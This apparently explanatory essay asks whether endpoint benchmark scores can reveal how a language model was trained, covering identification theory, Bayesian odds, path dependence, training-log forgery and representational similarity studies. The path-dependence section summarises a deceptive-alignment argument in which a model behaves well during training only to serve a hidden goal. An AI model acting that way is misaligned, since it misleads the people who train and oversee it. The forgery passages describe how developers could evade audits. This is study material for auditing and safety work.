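# Can endpoint evaluations reveal how an AI model was trained?

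## What counts as a training history, and what does an endpoint evaluation record?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers, customers and regulators mostly judge a model by comparing its scores on standard tests after training. But they also want to know some things about how it was trained, such as whether its developer copied a competitor's model, whether the training data included certain books, or which step of training produced an unwanted behaviour. Answering these questions from test scores means inferring a cause from its effect. How well that can work depends on what training consists of and what the tests measure.

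### How a model gets its weights

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is higher when that probability is lower. An algorithm called an optimiser repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the average loss. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. In *How a model got its weights*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out that researchers often study only the last checkpoint, which shows what one set of weights does but almost nothing about how training produced it.

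*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A third stage taught the models to handle long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-weight model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-weight model. These stages were followed by post-training, the set of stages that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

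Post-training methods differ in whose text the model learns from and how much feedback it gets. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce fixed example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers and rewards those that an automatic check finds correct. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the model also writes its own answers, but a second model, the teacher, scores them token by token. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the methods by how dense their feedback is, with RLVR giving one reward for a whole answer and SFT and OPD giving a signal at every token. OPD is one form of distillation, which broadly means any training of one model on another's outputs.

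The reasoning models in the Olmo 3 family went through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RLVR. DPO trains on pairs of answers where one is preferable. Other developers use different sequences. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by four stages of reinforcement learning, starting with mathematics, puzzles and code and ending with chat style.

A training history is everything that produced the finished model: initial weights, data and their order, objectives, stages, optimiser and settings. It can include parallel or repeated runs. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the developers ran midtraining twice in parallel, merged the resulting weights, and used evaluations to decide which checkpoints to keep, so test scores influenced the model before its final evaluation. They also ran each post-training stage several times with different settings.

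The weights alone do not determine how training would continue, because optimisers also store information about recent updates. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran midtraining for an earlier model, OLMo 2, from a checkpoint that included this information as well as the weights. The training state consists of the weights, the optimiser's stored information and anything else that determines the next training steps.

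### What a panel measures

An endpoint is the finished model, or whichever single checkpoint someone chooses to evaluate. An endpoint panel is a fixed set of benchmark and behavioural scores measured on it. Ettinger and colleagues report sixteen benchmarks for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and compare it with other models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which was trained on roughly six times as many tokens. Olmo scores 80.6 and Qwen 80.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition; 91.5 and 91.2 on HumanEvalPlus, a programming test; and 30.9 and 30.7 on PopQA, a test of factual recall. The models match to within half a point on these three benchmarks, but on IFBench, which tests instruction following, Olmo scores 68.1 and Qwen 37.3. Whether two endpoints match therefore depends on which scores are in the panel and how large a difference is allowed.

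*No Second Run* (2026) finds that scores on the same benchmark can also differ greatly depending on whether the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, puts worked examples in the prompt, or just asks the question. A small amount of SFT before testing also changed the rankings in one group of pretraining checkpoints. The checkpoint from step 159,000 fell from first to third, while the one from step 210,000 rose from sixth to first.

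Behavioural scores rest on similar choices. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) count an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain one of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot". This rule agreed with a trained classifier on 97 to 99% of answers, but the refusal rate still depends on the prompts and the rule as well as the model.

### Histories, endpoints and scores

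A training history h, including its random seeds, produces an endpoint e(h). A panel of evaluations B maps that endpoint to a list of scores, B(e(h)), from which an auditor tries to infer the history. If two histories h and h′ give B(e(h)) = B(e(h′)), the auditor cannot tell them apart from the scores, so the history is identifiable only if different histories always give different scores.

Economists call two structures observationally equivalent when they imply the same distribution of data (Dufour and Hsiao, *Identification*, 2007). Distributions matter for language models too, because a model that samples its answers can score slightly differently each time. Dufour and Hsiao's simplest example is a quantity whose average is μ₁ − μ₂. With enough data we can estimate the difference precisely, but we can never determine μ₁ or μ₂ separately. They also discuss weak identification, where a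 quantity can be recovered in principle but barely in practice. Two training histories whose true scores differ by a tenth of a point would be similarly hard to tell apart.

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Several combinations of fruit add up to $10, but six oranges would cost too much. *A general theory of identification* (2020) calls the set of values compatible with the data and the assumptions the identification region. Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called underspecification.

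A panel of ordinary size cannot identify a model's complete training history, because there are far more possible histories than possible results. Sixteen scores, each between 0 and 100 and rounded to a tenth of a point, allow about 10⁴⁸ different results. Fifty documents have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, and a pretraining set holds vastly more than fifty documents. Huge numbers of histories must therefore share the same scores, however training works. This argument doesn't rule out answering coarser questions, such as whether the developer distilled the model, which has only two possible answers.

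### Five things an auditor might want to know

Dufour and Hsiao's definition covers coarser questions directly. A feature of the history is identifiable if it is the same in every history that fits the evidence. It therefore helps to specify which feature is in dispute, because people who ask "how did they train it?" may mean any of five.

The most demanding definition of a training history is the exact run, with its initial weights, every batch of data in order, and every setting. The counting argument shows that an evaluation panel can't identify this run.

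Identifying the order of stages requires much less detail. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five post-training paths. One runs SFT, then DPO, then GRPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm), and another swaps the last two stages. An auditor who only wants to know the order has to tell these two paths apart and can ignore nearly everything else.

Someone with a copyright claim, or a suspicion that test questions leaked into the training set, wants to know whether the developer used certain data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* studies this question in a controlled experiment that compares a treated model with a control, both post-trained with the same settings. During midtraining, the data-loading program reads either the original chunk of text or a substitute at each position, so the experimenters know exactly which text was used.

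A competitor may care only about the type of recipe, especially whether it included distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) measures how closely a model's responses resemble those of thirteen candidate sources and tracks this resemblance across public sequences of checkpoints. In one sequence, AceReason 14B, a base model is trained by distillation from DeepSeek-R1 and then by reinforcement learning. The source assigned to a sequence may not be the only contributor to its training data, so an answer about the recipe can be correct but incomplete.

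Finally, one might ask what caused a single property, such as a political leaning or a tendency to refuse. Even a perfect record of h is not enough to answer this, because a causal claim concerns a history that did not happen, such as one in which the developer skipped DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* compares several training paths for this reason. Each stage starts from the previous checkpoint, so a single sequence cannot separate a stage's effects from what it inherited. Biderman and colleagues, in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), want researchers to investigate such questions by studying the training process, not only finished models.

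A panel may settle one of these matters and leave another open. Take four possible histories, with invented scores on two tests:

| History | Distilled? | Order of stages | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | SFT, RLVR | 70 | 55 |
| h₂ | yes | RLVR, SFT | 70 | 55 |
| h₃ | no | SFT, RLVR | 70 | 48 |
| h₄ | no | RLVR, SFT | 64 | 48 |

An auditor who sees scores of 70 on the first test and 55 on the second can conclude that the model was distilled, but can't determine the order of training. Scores of 64 and 48 are enough to establish both. If the auditor had run only the first test and seen 70, they couldn't tell whether the model was distilled or in what order it was trained.

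### When the scores only shift the odds

In practice, a pattern of scores is usually more common after one kind of training than after another. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much seeing that pattern should change our estimate of how the model was trained.

Suppose an auditor begins with a 30% probability that a developer distilled a certain model. The panel then shows a pattern, perhaps strong mathematics with weak factual recall, that appears in 60% of distilled models. It is tempting to count that as evidence of distillation. But if the pattern also appears in 60% of models trained without distillation, the new probability is

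(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.30,

and the auditor has learned nothing. If it appears in only 20% of the others, the result is

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56.

The ratio between the two rates, here three to one, determines how much the result changes the odds. A second test with the same ratio would raise the probability from 56% to about 79% if the two results were independent given the training history. Two mathematics benchmarks will rarely meet that condition. The prior also matters. If the auditor starts at 5%, a single result with the same ratio raises the probability to only about 14%.

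Dufour and Hsiao warn that a Bayesian who starts with a proper prior always ends with a proper posterior, even if the data carry no information about the question. The data can change the probability only if the quantity is identifiable in the ordinary sense. So an auditor who tests a model at length and then reports a 30% chance of distillation may just be restating the prior. In practice, the 20% in the example has to come from running the same panel on models whose histories are already known.

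### Path dependence

Whether models with different training histories get different scores depends partly on how much the effects of earlier training persist. Training is path-dependent when its result depends on the route or order of training, even when the last phase is the same. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from a debate on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

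In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves some other goal. Such a model acts the same throughout training as a sincerely well-behaved one. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (August 2022) therefore asks how training selects among solutions that fit equally well, and sketches two possible scenarios.

When path dependence is high, separate training runs can produce very different models, and predicting the outcome requires following the particular path. Hubinger's evidence for this included repeated fine-tunings of BERT, an older language model, on exactly the same data. The resulting models sometimes generalised in completely different ways. When path dependence is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. For this Hubinger cited grokking, in which a network performs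 poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. Hubinger also cited a finding that, among solutions that perform well, gradient descent reaches particular ones about as often as random sampling of weights would. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and granted that there was a continuum.

Less than two weeks later, in September 2022, Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger published *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, which defines path dependence more broadly, as any sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. They also described its extremes. At the high extreme, circuits (small parts of the model's internal machinery) that form early survive to the end but differ between runs, and the model's broad properties hardly change late in training. At the low extreme, different runs give similar results, the order of learning doesn't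 matter, and late circuits replace early ones. They reduced this to two measurable questions: how well does the middle of a run predict its end, and how well does one run predict another with slightly different settings? They left open whether the answers are correlated.

One commenter doubted that a single answer could hold for all of machine learning, and said low path dependence is very hard to prove because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically every input. Later evidence supports the doubt about a single answer. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023), Robert Kirk noted that separate fine-tunings of BERT often end up in disconnected regions of weight space, while those of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, do not. He inferred that fine-tuning the largest models of the time was probably path-dependent,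 because their pretraining had stopped far from convergence. This was a two-hour piece of speculation, but if it is right, path dependence is a matter of degree that developers can influence.

Newer results suggest a lower estimate of how much an endpoint evaluation reveals about training. Trott describes experiments with models that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Their predictions first converged, then diverged, then slowly converged again, more so in larger models. This is evidence that the effects of initial weights can shrink during training, but it does not show that the effects of different data or a different order of stages shrink too.

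Auditing by scores depends on path dependence, because it works only if different training histories lead to different scores. If two histories end in the same endpoint, no test of that endpoint can tell them apart, and only records will help. When scores do differ, the differences also have to track the feature in question. Scatter from random seeds, like that among the BERT fine-tunings, makes the scores of distilled and undistilled models overlap, which brings the two rates in Bayes' rule closer together.

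Path dependence can also exist without showing up in the panel's results. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports networks with matching behaviour whose internal representations still differ according to their histories. Lu and colleagues deliberately produced such a case in language models. They made six copies of one partly trained OLMo 2 model, trained each on a different kind of text for a last 500 million tokens of pretraining, and put all six through identical SFT. The copies then scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and general capability. After a further round of identical training, the copy whose pretraining had ended on safety text refused harmful requests clearly more often than the one that had ended on ordinary web text.

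## Why can different training histories produce the same results?

Three steps lead from a training history to a list of scores. Training turns the history into weights, the weights determine how the model responds to every possible input, and the panel reduces those responses to a few numbers. At each step, different starting points can give the same result, so a difference between two histories can disappear at any of them. An auditor who has the weights can still detect some of these differences, depending on the step at which they disappear.

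### From history to weights

An optimiser updates the weights using the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training normally averages the gradients over a batch of examples and makes one update from the average. Many different batches have the same average gradient, so they can produce the same update.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and the loss ½(w − x)² on an example x, so the gradient is w − x. The average gradient is w − 2 on both the batch {1, 3} and the batch {2, 2}, so the two batches cause the same update whatever the value of w. A developer who trained only on {1, 3} could hand over a log that lists only {2, 2}, and an inspector who repeated the calculation would find nothing wrong.

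Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe how a training log can be forged in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. The log contains the model's checkpoints, the batch used at each step and the training settings. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the step, and accepts it if the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. Some tolerance is necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The forger keeps all the checkpoints and replaces only the batches.

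Forging means replacing a training batch with different examples that produce nearly the same update. It is provably possible if each update averages over a batch, the original and replacement examples are independent draws from the same distribution, and the verifier allows some error, however small. Let σ² be the variance of a single example's update, summed over all the weights. For batches of b examples, the chance that an average update lands more than ε from its expected value is at most σ²/(bε²). Two batches whose updates both land within ε of that value have updates within 2ε of each other, so one can replace the other if the verifier allows an error of 2ε.

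If σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the chance of a miss is at most 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. But a forger may need a substitute at every step, and a 99% guarantee per step falls to about 0.004% over 1,000 steps. Larger batches restore the guarantee. In the strongest version of the theorem, the forger chooses the batch size and can draw unlimited new examples. Under those conditions, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that the forger can replace with entirely different examples. The theorem proves that such forgeries exist but doesn't show how to construct them.

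Thudi and colleagues also tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, testing a sample of individual training steps. To hide the use of one image, they drew random batches from the remaining images and kept the batch that best reproduced the next checkpoint. With batches of 1,000, the distance from the true checkpoint was about 10⁻⁶. The distance stayed below 10⁻⁴ when they drew from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset.

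This is a problem for anyone who needs to prove that they removed data from a model. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased. Developers may respond with what researchers call unlearning, which means retraining without the data or adjusting the weights to imitate a retrained model. But if a log without the data fits the existing checkpoints, a developer can leave the model unchanged and still claim to have removed the data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor the log can prove removal. The developer has to show, in a way outsiders can check, that they ran a suitable procedure.

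They go further and argue that nobody can attribute a model's failure to particular training data unless the training procedure rules out forging. I would make a weaker claim. When two datasets fit the same log, an auditor can't be sure which one the developer used, even though the developer used only one.

### How often would this happen?

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) reply in *The Measure of Deception* that examples that could be used for forgery are extremely rare among natural data. They calculate the volume occupied by examples whose gradients come within ε of a target gradient. For linear regression with d input dimensions, these examples fill at most a fraction d/(d − 1) × ε/R² of a region of radius R. With d = 100, R = 1 and ε = 0.001, this limit is about 0.1%. For small enough ε, the fraction shrinks much faster, like εᵈ. For smooth models in general, the volume shrinks like ε^((d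 − r)/2), where r is an upper bound on the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on its gradient. A forger would therefore have to construct unusual examples, which a statistical test of the supposed training batches might detect.

The one-weight model shows how this fits with the earlier theorem. Suppose examples are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and a forger wants a pair whose average is within 0.01 of 2. About 1% of random pairs qualify, so a few hundred draws will probably find one. If ten independent averages had to match equally well, as they might in a model with more weights, the share would fall to about 10⁻²⁰. Larger batches raise the share because their averages cluster more tightly around 2. About 22% of random batches of 1,000 have an average within 0.01 of 2.

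Dixit and colleagues find the same dependence on batch size. Their bound gets looser as batches grow, and if the forger replaces only one example, any replacement works once the batch is large enough. Their result also covers only a single update, so it doesn't show whether a forger could make a visible change now and repair it later. It assumes data that vary continuously, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. At a fixed tolerance, the general bound grows without limit as the number of data dimensions increases, so it is informative only if the tolerance shrinks as well.

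Whether forgery works in practice also depends on how much error an honest log produces. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this error by repeating the training steps of four small networks, then ran existing forging attacks on the same kinds of logs. When an attack replaced a whole batch, its errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and 100 times in a third, less precise one, so a verifier would easily notice. Replacing a single example was sometimes much harder to detect, because the error ranged from about the honest level to nearly 100,000 times higher, depending on the example and the stage of training.

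Hardware also matters, because a verifier without the original hardware may have to accept errors that a forger can match. For the digit classifier, repeating a step on the same graphics card gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, or zero if the software always added numbers in the same order. On a different card, the errors were about 10⁻⁶ even with the order fixed, as large as those in the 2021 forgeries. The batch sizes differed, so the comparison is loose.

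Suliman and colleagues also asked whether a forgery could be exact. In a fully connected network trained on one example at a time, two different examples with ordinary class labels never produce the same gradient. Larger batches can have infinitely many exact substitutes, but these may contain impossible values, such as pixels brighter than white. Nobody has an efficient way to find valid substitutes, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding them may be computationally infeasible.

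Some different training sets must still produce identical weights, because the counting argument about scores applies to weights too. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, so there are about 2 to the power 1.1 × 10¹¹ possible weight files. Even if every token had only two possible values, there would be far more possible training sets of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's pretraining set: 2 to the power 5.9 × 10¹². Almost all of those training sets are gibberish, however, and two developers who honestly trained on different text would be very unlikely to end up with identical weights. The main danger at this step is therefore a developer who deliberately misreports small parts of the data. Even when only one plausible dataset could have produced a set of weights, an auditor may be unable to identify it.

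### From weights to function

Different weights can also compute the same function. In the network y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x), ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With x = 1, the output is 1 whether the weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). The outputs also match for every other x, because multiplying w₁ by a positive number multiplies the ReLU's output by that number, and dividing w₂ by the same number cancels the change. This property is called a rescaling symmetry. No test of the outputs can tell the two networks apart, although the difference is obvious to anyone who reads the weights.

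More training makes the difference visible in the outputs. Suppose the target is 2 and the loss is ½(y − 2)². At y = 1, the gradient is −w₂ for the first weight and −w₁ for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), and the output becomes 1.21. It moves (10, 0.1) to (10.01, 1.1), and the output becomes about 11.01. The second output rises much more because the large first weight produces a large gradient for the small second weight.

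Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, this moves every weight here by almost exactly 0.1, which reduces the discrepancy without removing it:

| Starting weights | Output before training | After one step of gradient descent | After one step of Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 11.01 | 2.02 |

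Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have the same kind of symmetry. In their attention layers, which control how much each token draws on the others, two matrices called queries and keys affect the result only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, asked whether any standard optimiser is equivariant, meaning it would keep the original and rescaled networks equivalent as training continued.

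The two copies don't stay equivalent under further training if both use the same learning rate. Suppose we multiply one matrix by a number c greater than 1 and divide its partner by c. The first matrix's gradient becomes c times smaller, but its update would have to be c times larger for the copy to stay equivalent to the original. Gradient descent makes the update c times smaller, and Adam leaves it about the same. Kim proves that equivalence also fails for all the standard optimisers that update each matrix using only that matrix's own gradients. An optimiser could avoid the problem by using both matrices to compute each update, or by making larger updates when gradients are smaller, but the standard ones do neither.

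Kim tested the effect on the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Kim divided one copy's query matrices by 8 and multiplied its key matrices by 8, which left the most likely next token unchanged at all 16,384 test positions. Kim then fine-tuned the edited copy and an unedited copy for 200 updates on the same batches and compared them with a reference copy whose paired matrices had equal overall size at the start. The edited copy's most likely token differed from the reference's at 7.3% of positions, compared with 0.65% for the unedited copy. When Kim balanced the matrices of both copies in this way before fine-tuning, their predictions were identical at every evaluation.

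This was a single run with a large artificial edit, which changed the ratio of queries to keys by a factor of 64. In Pythia 410M, a public model with many saved checkpoints, the ratio drifted by a factor of up to about 6 during ordinary pretraining. A separate experiment by Kim, with seven random seeds, gives firmer evidence that such edits can affect later training. Kim rescaled several kinds of matrix pairs in a 124-million-weight model, which changed its loss by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more updates, the edited model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the unedited model. With the matrices balanced at the restart and every 50 updates afterwards, the edited model's perplexity was 20.85.

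Two models can give the same answer to every possible question and still learn differently from further training. Comparing their weights directly has limits too, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 units apart but give identical results. An auditor therefore has to account for this kind of rescaling before treating distance between weights as evidence of different training.

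### From function to scores

Much more information disappears when a panel summarises what a model does. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, so each gets 200 wrong. If they fail on the same 200 questions, they never differ in correctness. If their failures don't overlap, they differ on 400 questions. If their failures are unrelated, about 40 will coincide by chance, and the models will differ on about 320 questions. More than 10²¹⁵ different patterns of right and wrong answers produce a score of 80%.

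Other averages have the same problem. Kim's edited copy of GPT-2 ranked a different token first than the reference did at 7.3% of positions, but its average loss was only 0.013 higher than the reference's 2.975. Someone who looked only at the average loss might have concluded that the edit changed almost nothing.

Keeping the individual answers solves this part of the problem without requiring the weights, but it gives no information about questions that the panel left out. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) conducted a large study of this gap in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training). Nothing in the pipeline favors one of these models over another, so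 arbitrary choices determine which one the developer gets.

Their experiments kept the model design and training data fixed and varied something that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed. They checked that the resulting models had similar held-out scores, then stress-tested them. Some tests compared performance across subgroups, such as people with different skin types. Others changed the source or quality of the test data, or made a small change to one input and checked whether the output changed unexpectedly.

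D'Amour and colleagues ran case studies in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and found underspecification in all four. Models with matching ordinary scores performed differently from one another on the stress tests, whereas a defect in the data would tend to affect them all alike. As an example of such a defect, they cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining it with a new seed would probably not help, because the ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data.

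Matching scores on one evaluation are weak evidence that two models will behave alike in other situations. A difference on a stress test is also weak evidence that the developers used different data or methods, unless it is larger than the usual variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

An evaluation can miss behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, a set of 1,000 random test prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it.

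### What access to the weights restores

An auditor who has the weights can run as many further tests as their resources allow, so they could in principle find any difference in behaviour. Much of this is also possible with black-box access, as long as the developer doesn't limit the queries. But the auditor still has to know what to look for, because nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

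An auditor with white-box access can recover all the information lost between weights and function, because they can see which of the equivalent sets of weights the developer has. The details that distinguish these sets may carry traces of training. For instance, the query and key matrices in Pythia 410M started out almost balanced, so their later imbalance reflects something that happened during training. But a developer who wanted to hide this could rescale the matrices without changing any of the model's answers.

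An auditor can't tell from the weights which of two equivalent batches the developer used, and a weight file normally omits the optimiser's state too. To answer a question such as whether one person's record was in a batch of thousands, the auditor needs records from the training run and some assurance that they are genuine, so cryptographic schemes such as *zkUnlearner* (2025) include defences against forging. Broader questions are less affected, because a developer who wanted to disguise an entire stage of training would have to replace many whole batches, which is much easier to detect than swapping one example.

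## Are models with matching accuracy the same inside?

Two models can match on a panel because their different training histories had the same effect, or because the panel doesn't measure the effects that differ. Researchers can investigate this by comparing the models' internal activity. When a network processes an input, each artificial neuron produces a number called its activation, and the activations in one layer make up that layer's representation of the input. If the representations of matched models still depend on earlier training, an auditor with white-box access might learn something about that training that the scores don't reflect.

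### Reversing the order of two tasks

Ertuğrul Mutlu tested this in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* by training pairs of small image classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 (task A) and then on 5 to 9 (task B), with ten passes through the data for each task. The other trained on B and then A.

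At that point the two networks would differ simply because each would do best on its latest task. Networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mutlu therefore added a third phase, C, in which both networks trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. Mutlu also cleared the optimiser's memory before phase C, so only the weights could carry over any effect of the earlier order.

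A pair counted as matched at the first checkpoint in phase C where both networks classified at least 97% of the test images correctly and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 updates.

Mutlu compared the matched networks' representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, one runs both networks on the same images and writes down the activations of one layer in a table, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, call the two tables X and Y. Then

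CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction is large when neurons in one network rise and fall across the images together with neurons in the other. The bottom removes the effect of overall scale, so the result lies between 0 and 1. If each layer had just one neuron, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two. Reordering the neurons doesn't change it, which is useful because the fifth neuron in one network has no special relationship to the fifth in another.

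Mutlu calculated CKA at two layers on 2,000 test images and defined a history score as 1 minus the average of the two values. A score of 0 means perfect agreement. The matched pairs had a mean score of 0.139, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.127 to 0.153, and no pair scored below 0.103.

The two networks in a matched pair also gave different answers on 3.06% of images, or about 306 of the 10,000 in the MNIST test set. The number of images they classified correctly differed by at most 20, which is possible because they got different images wrong.

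### Does the difference last, and does it matter?

Mutlu trained five pairs for 50,000 updates in phase C, or about 128 passes through the data. The mean history score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. With so few pairs, the increase could be due to chance, but the score showed no sign of falling. This may be because networks that already classify almost every training image correctly receive very small gradients, so further training does not make their representations more similar.

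The original tasks used different digits, so Mutlu also ran a version in which both tasks used all ten, upright in task A and rotated by 90 degrees in task B. All five pairs matched in accuracy. Their mean history score was 0.162, and the paired models gave different answers on 3.17% of images. The effect therefore doesn't depend on learning separate sets of labels.

Another experiment tested a possible mechanism, neurons that stop learning. A ReLU neuron's gradient is zero whenever its input is negative, so a neuron whose input is negative on every image stops learning. LeakyReLU lets through 1% of a negative input, which allows such a neuron to recover. After 50,000 updates, the mean history score was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU. The score was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but a standard test gave p = 0.097. The ReLU pairs' accuracies also differed by 0.58 points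 on average at that stage, well outside the matching tolerance, so this comparison is weak evidence about matched models.

To find out whether the representations contained different information, Mutlu froze all 20 original pairs after 10,000 updates and trained a new linear classifier on one layer of each network. With 500 labelled images per digit, the new classifiers' accuracies were within half a point of each other. With 50 per digit, the networks that had learned the low digits first were 0.58 points more accurate. When Mutlu repeated this with five different starting points for the classifiers, those networks did better on average in 15 of the 20 pairs.

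This small advantage is more useful to an auditor than the history score, which shows that two networks differ but not which one learned the low digits first. An auditor who had both networks from a pair and guessed that the one with the better new classifier learned the low digits first would have been right 15 times out of 20. This rule would need testing on new pairs, and it may partly reflect overall quality, because the networks that learned the low digits first were also slightly more accurate (98.60% against 98.48%).

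### How much difference would chance produce?

Only the order of the first two tasks differed within each pair, so the task order caused the difference in representations. But Mutlu did not train comparison pairs that shared a task order and differed only in the random order of their batches, so we can't tell whether 0.139 is unusually high. If reshuffling the batches within task A also produced a score of about 0.14, we could infer from the score that something early in training had differed, but not what.

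Very small early differences can have large effects. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on identical batches. In image classifiers, changing a single weight at the start reliably led to a different solution, in the sense that the loss rose along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. Earlier and larger changes also produced less similar representations. The same changes had much less effect on the loss when made just 0.5% of the way through training.

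Pretrained networks were far more stable, but more pretraining did not always help. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable during fine-tuning. This counts against Robert Kirk's suggestion that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less path-dependent.

*FlowGenesis* (2026), which describes networks that change their number of neurons as they train, gives a rough idea of how large Mutlu's missing baseline might be. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, networks that started at the same size with different random seeds had CKA values of 0.870 to 0.906. That is 0.094 to 0.130 on Mutlu's scale, not far below 0.139. The comparison is loose because the data and architecture differ and Mutlu's pairs shared their initial weights.

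In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five MNIST networks with the same recipe and different seeds. They rotated one network's representation to fit another's as closely as possible, then applied the first network's final layer to the second network's activations. The outputs still had an error of about 13%. From the average outputs for each digit, they identified which network the final layer came from in all 20 combinations. When they used only the accuracy on each digit, they did no better than chance (25%).

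Truong and Phan could thus identify a particular run from internal measurements, but not from the scores. They could do so only because they already had all the candidate networks. Recognising a kind of training history is harder, because the signal has to be common to many runs with that history and absent from runs without it.

The disagreements in Mutlu's predictions are better evidence that task order had more effect than ordinary randomness would. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in batch order or initial weights. The two networks in a pair disagreed about as often as a single network made a mistake, or slightly less. Their disagreement rate could be at most twice the error rate, which would happen if their mistakes never overlapped.

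After 10,000 updates, Mutlu's networks had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52% and disagreed on 2.74% of images, nearly double what Jiang and colleagues' result would suggest. If these figures refer to the same test images, the networks could have disagreed on at most 2.92%, the sum of their error rates, so they hardly ever made the same mistake. However, Jiang and colleagues used harder datasets and different architectures, so only a control group of network pairs trained on MNIST could show whether this disagreement is unusually high.

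### What CKA can miss or exaggerate

CKA also responds to differences that have no effect on a network's answers. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, and their activations on four images are (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). In a second network, the first neuron's activations are twice as large, but the second neuron's activations and the network's answers are the same. After subtracting each neuron's average activation, the CKA is 80/√(32 × 272) ≈ 0.857, which gives a history score of 0.143.

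Yet the two networks can give exactly the same answers, because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have a history score as high as Mutlu's. Rescaling can't fully explain the scores of Mutlu's pairs, whose predictions differed, but it makes the size of the score hard to interpret.

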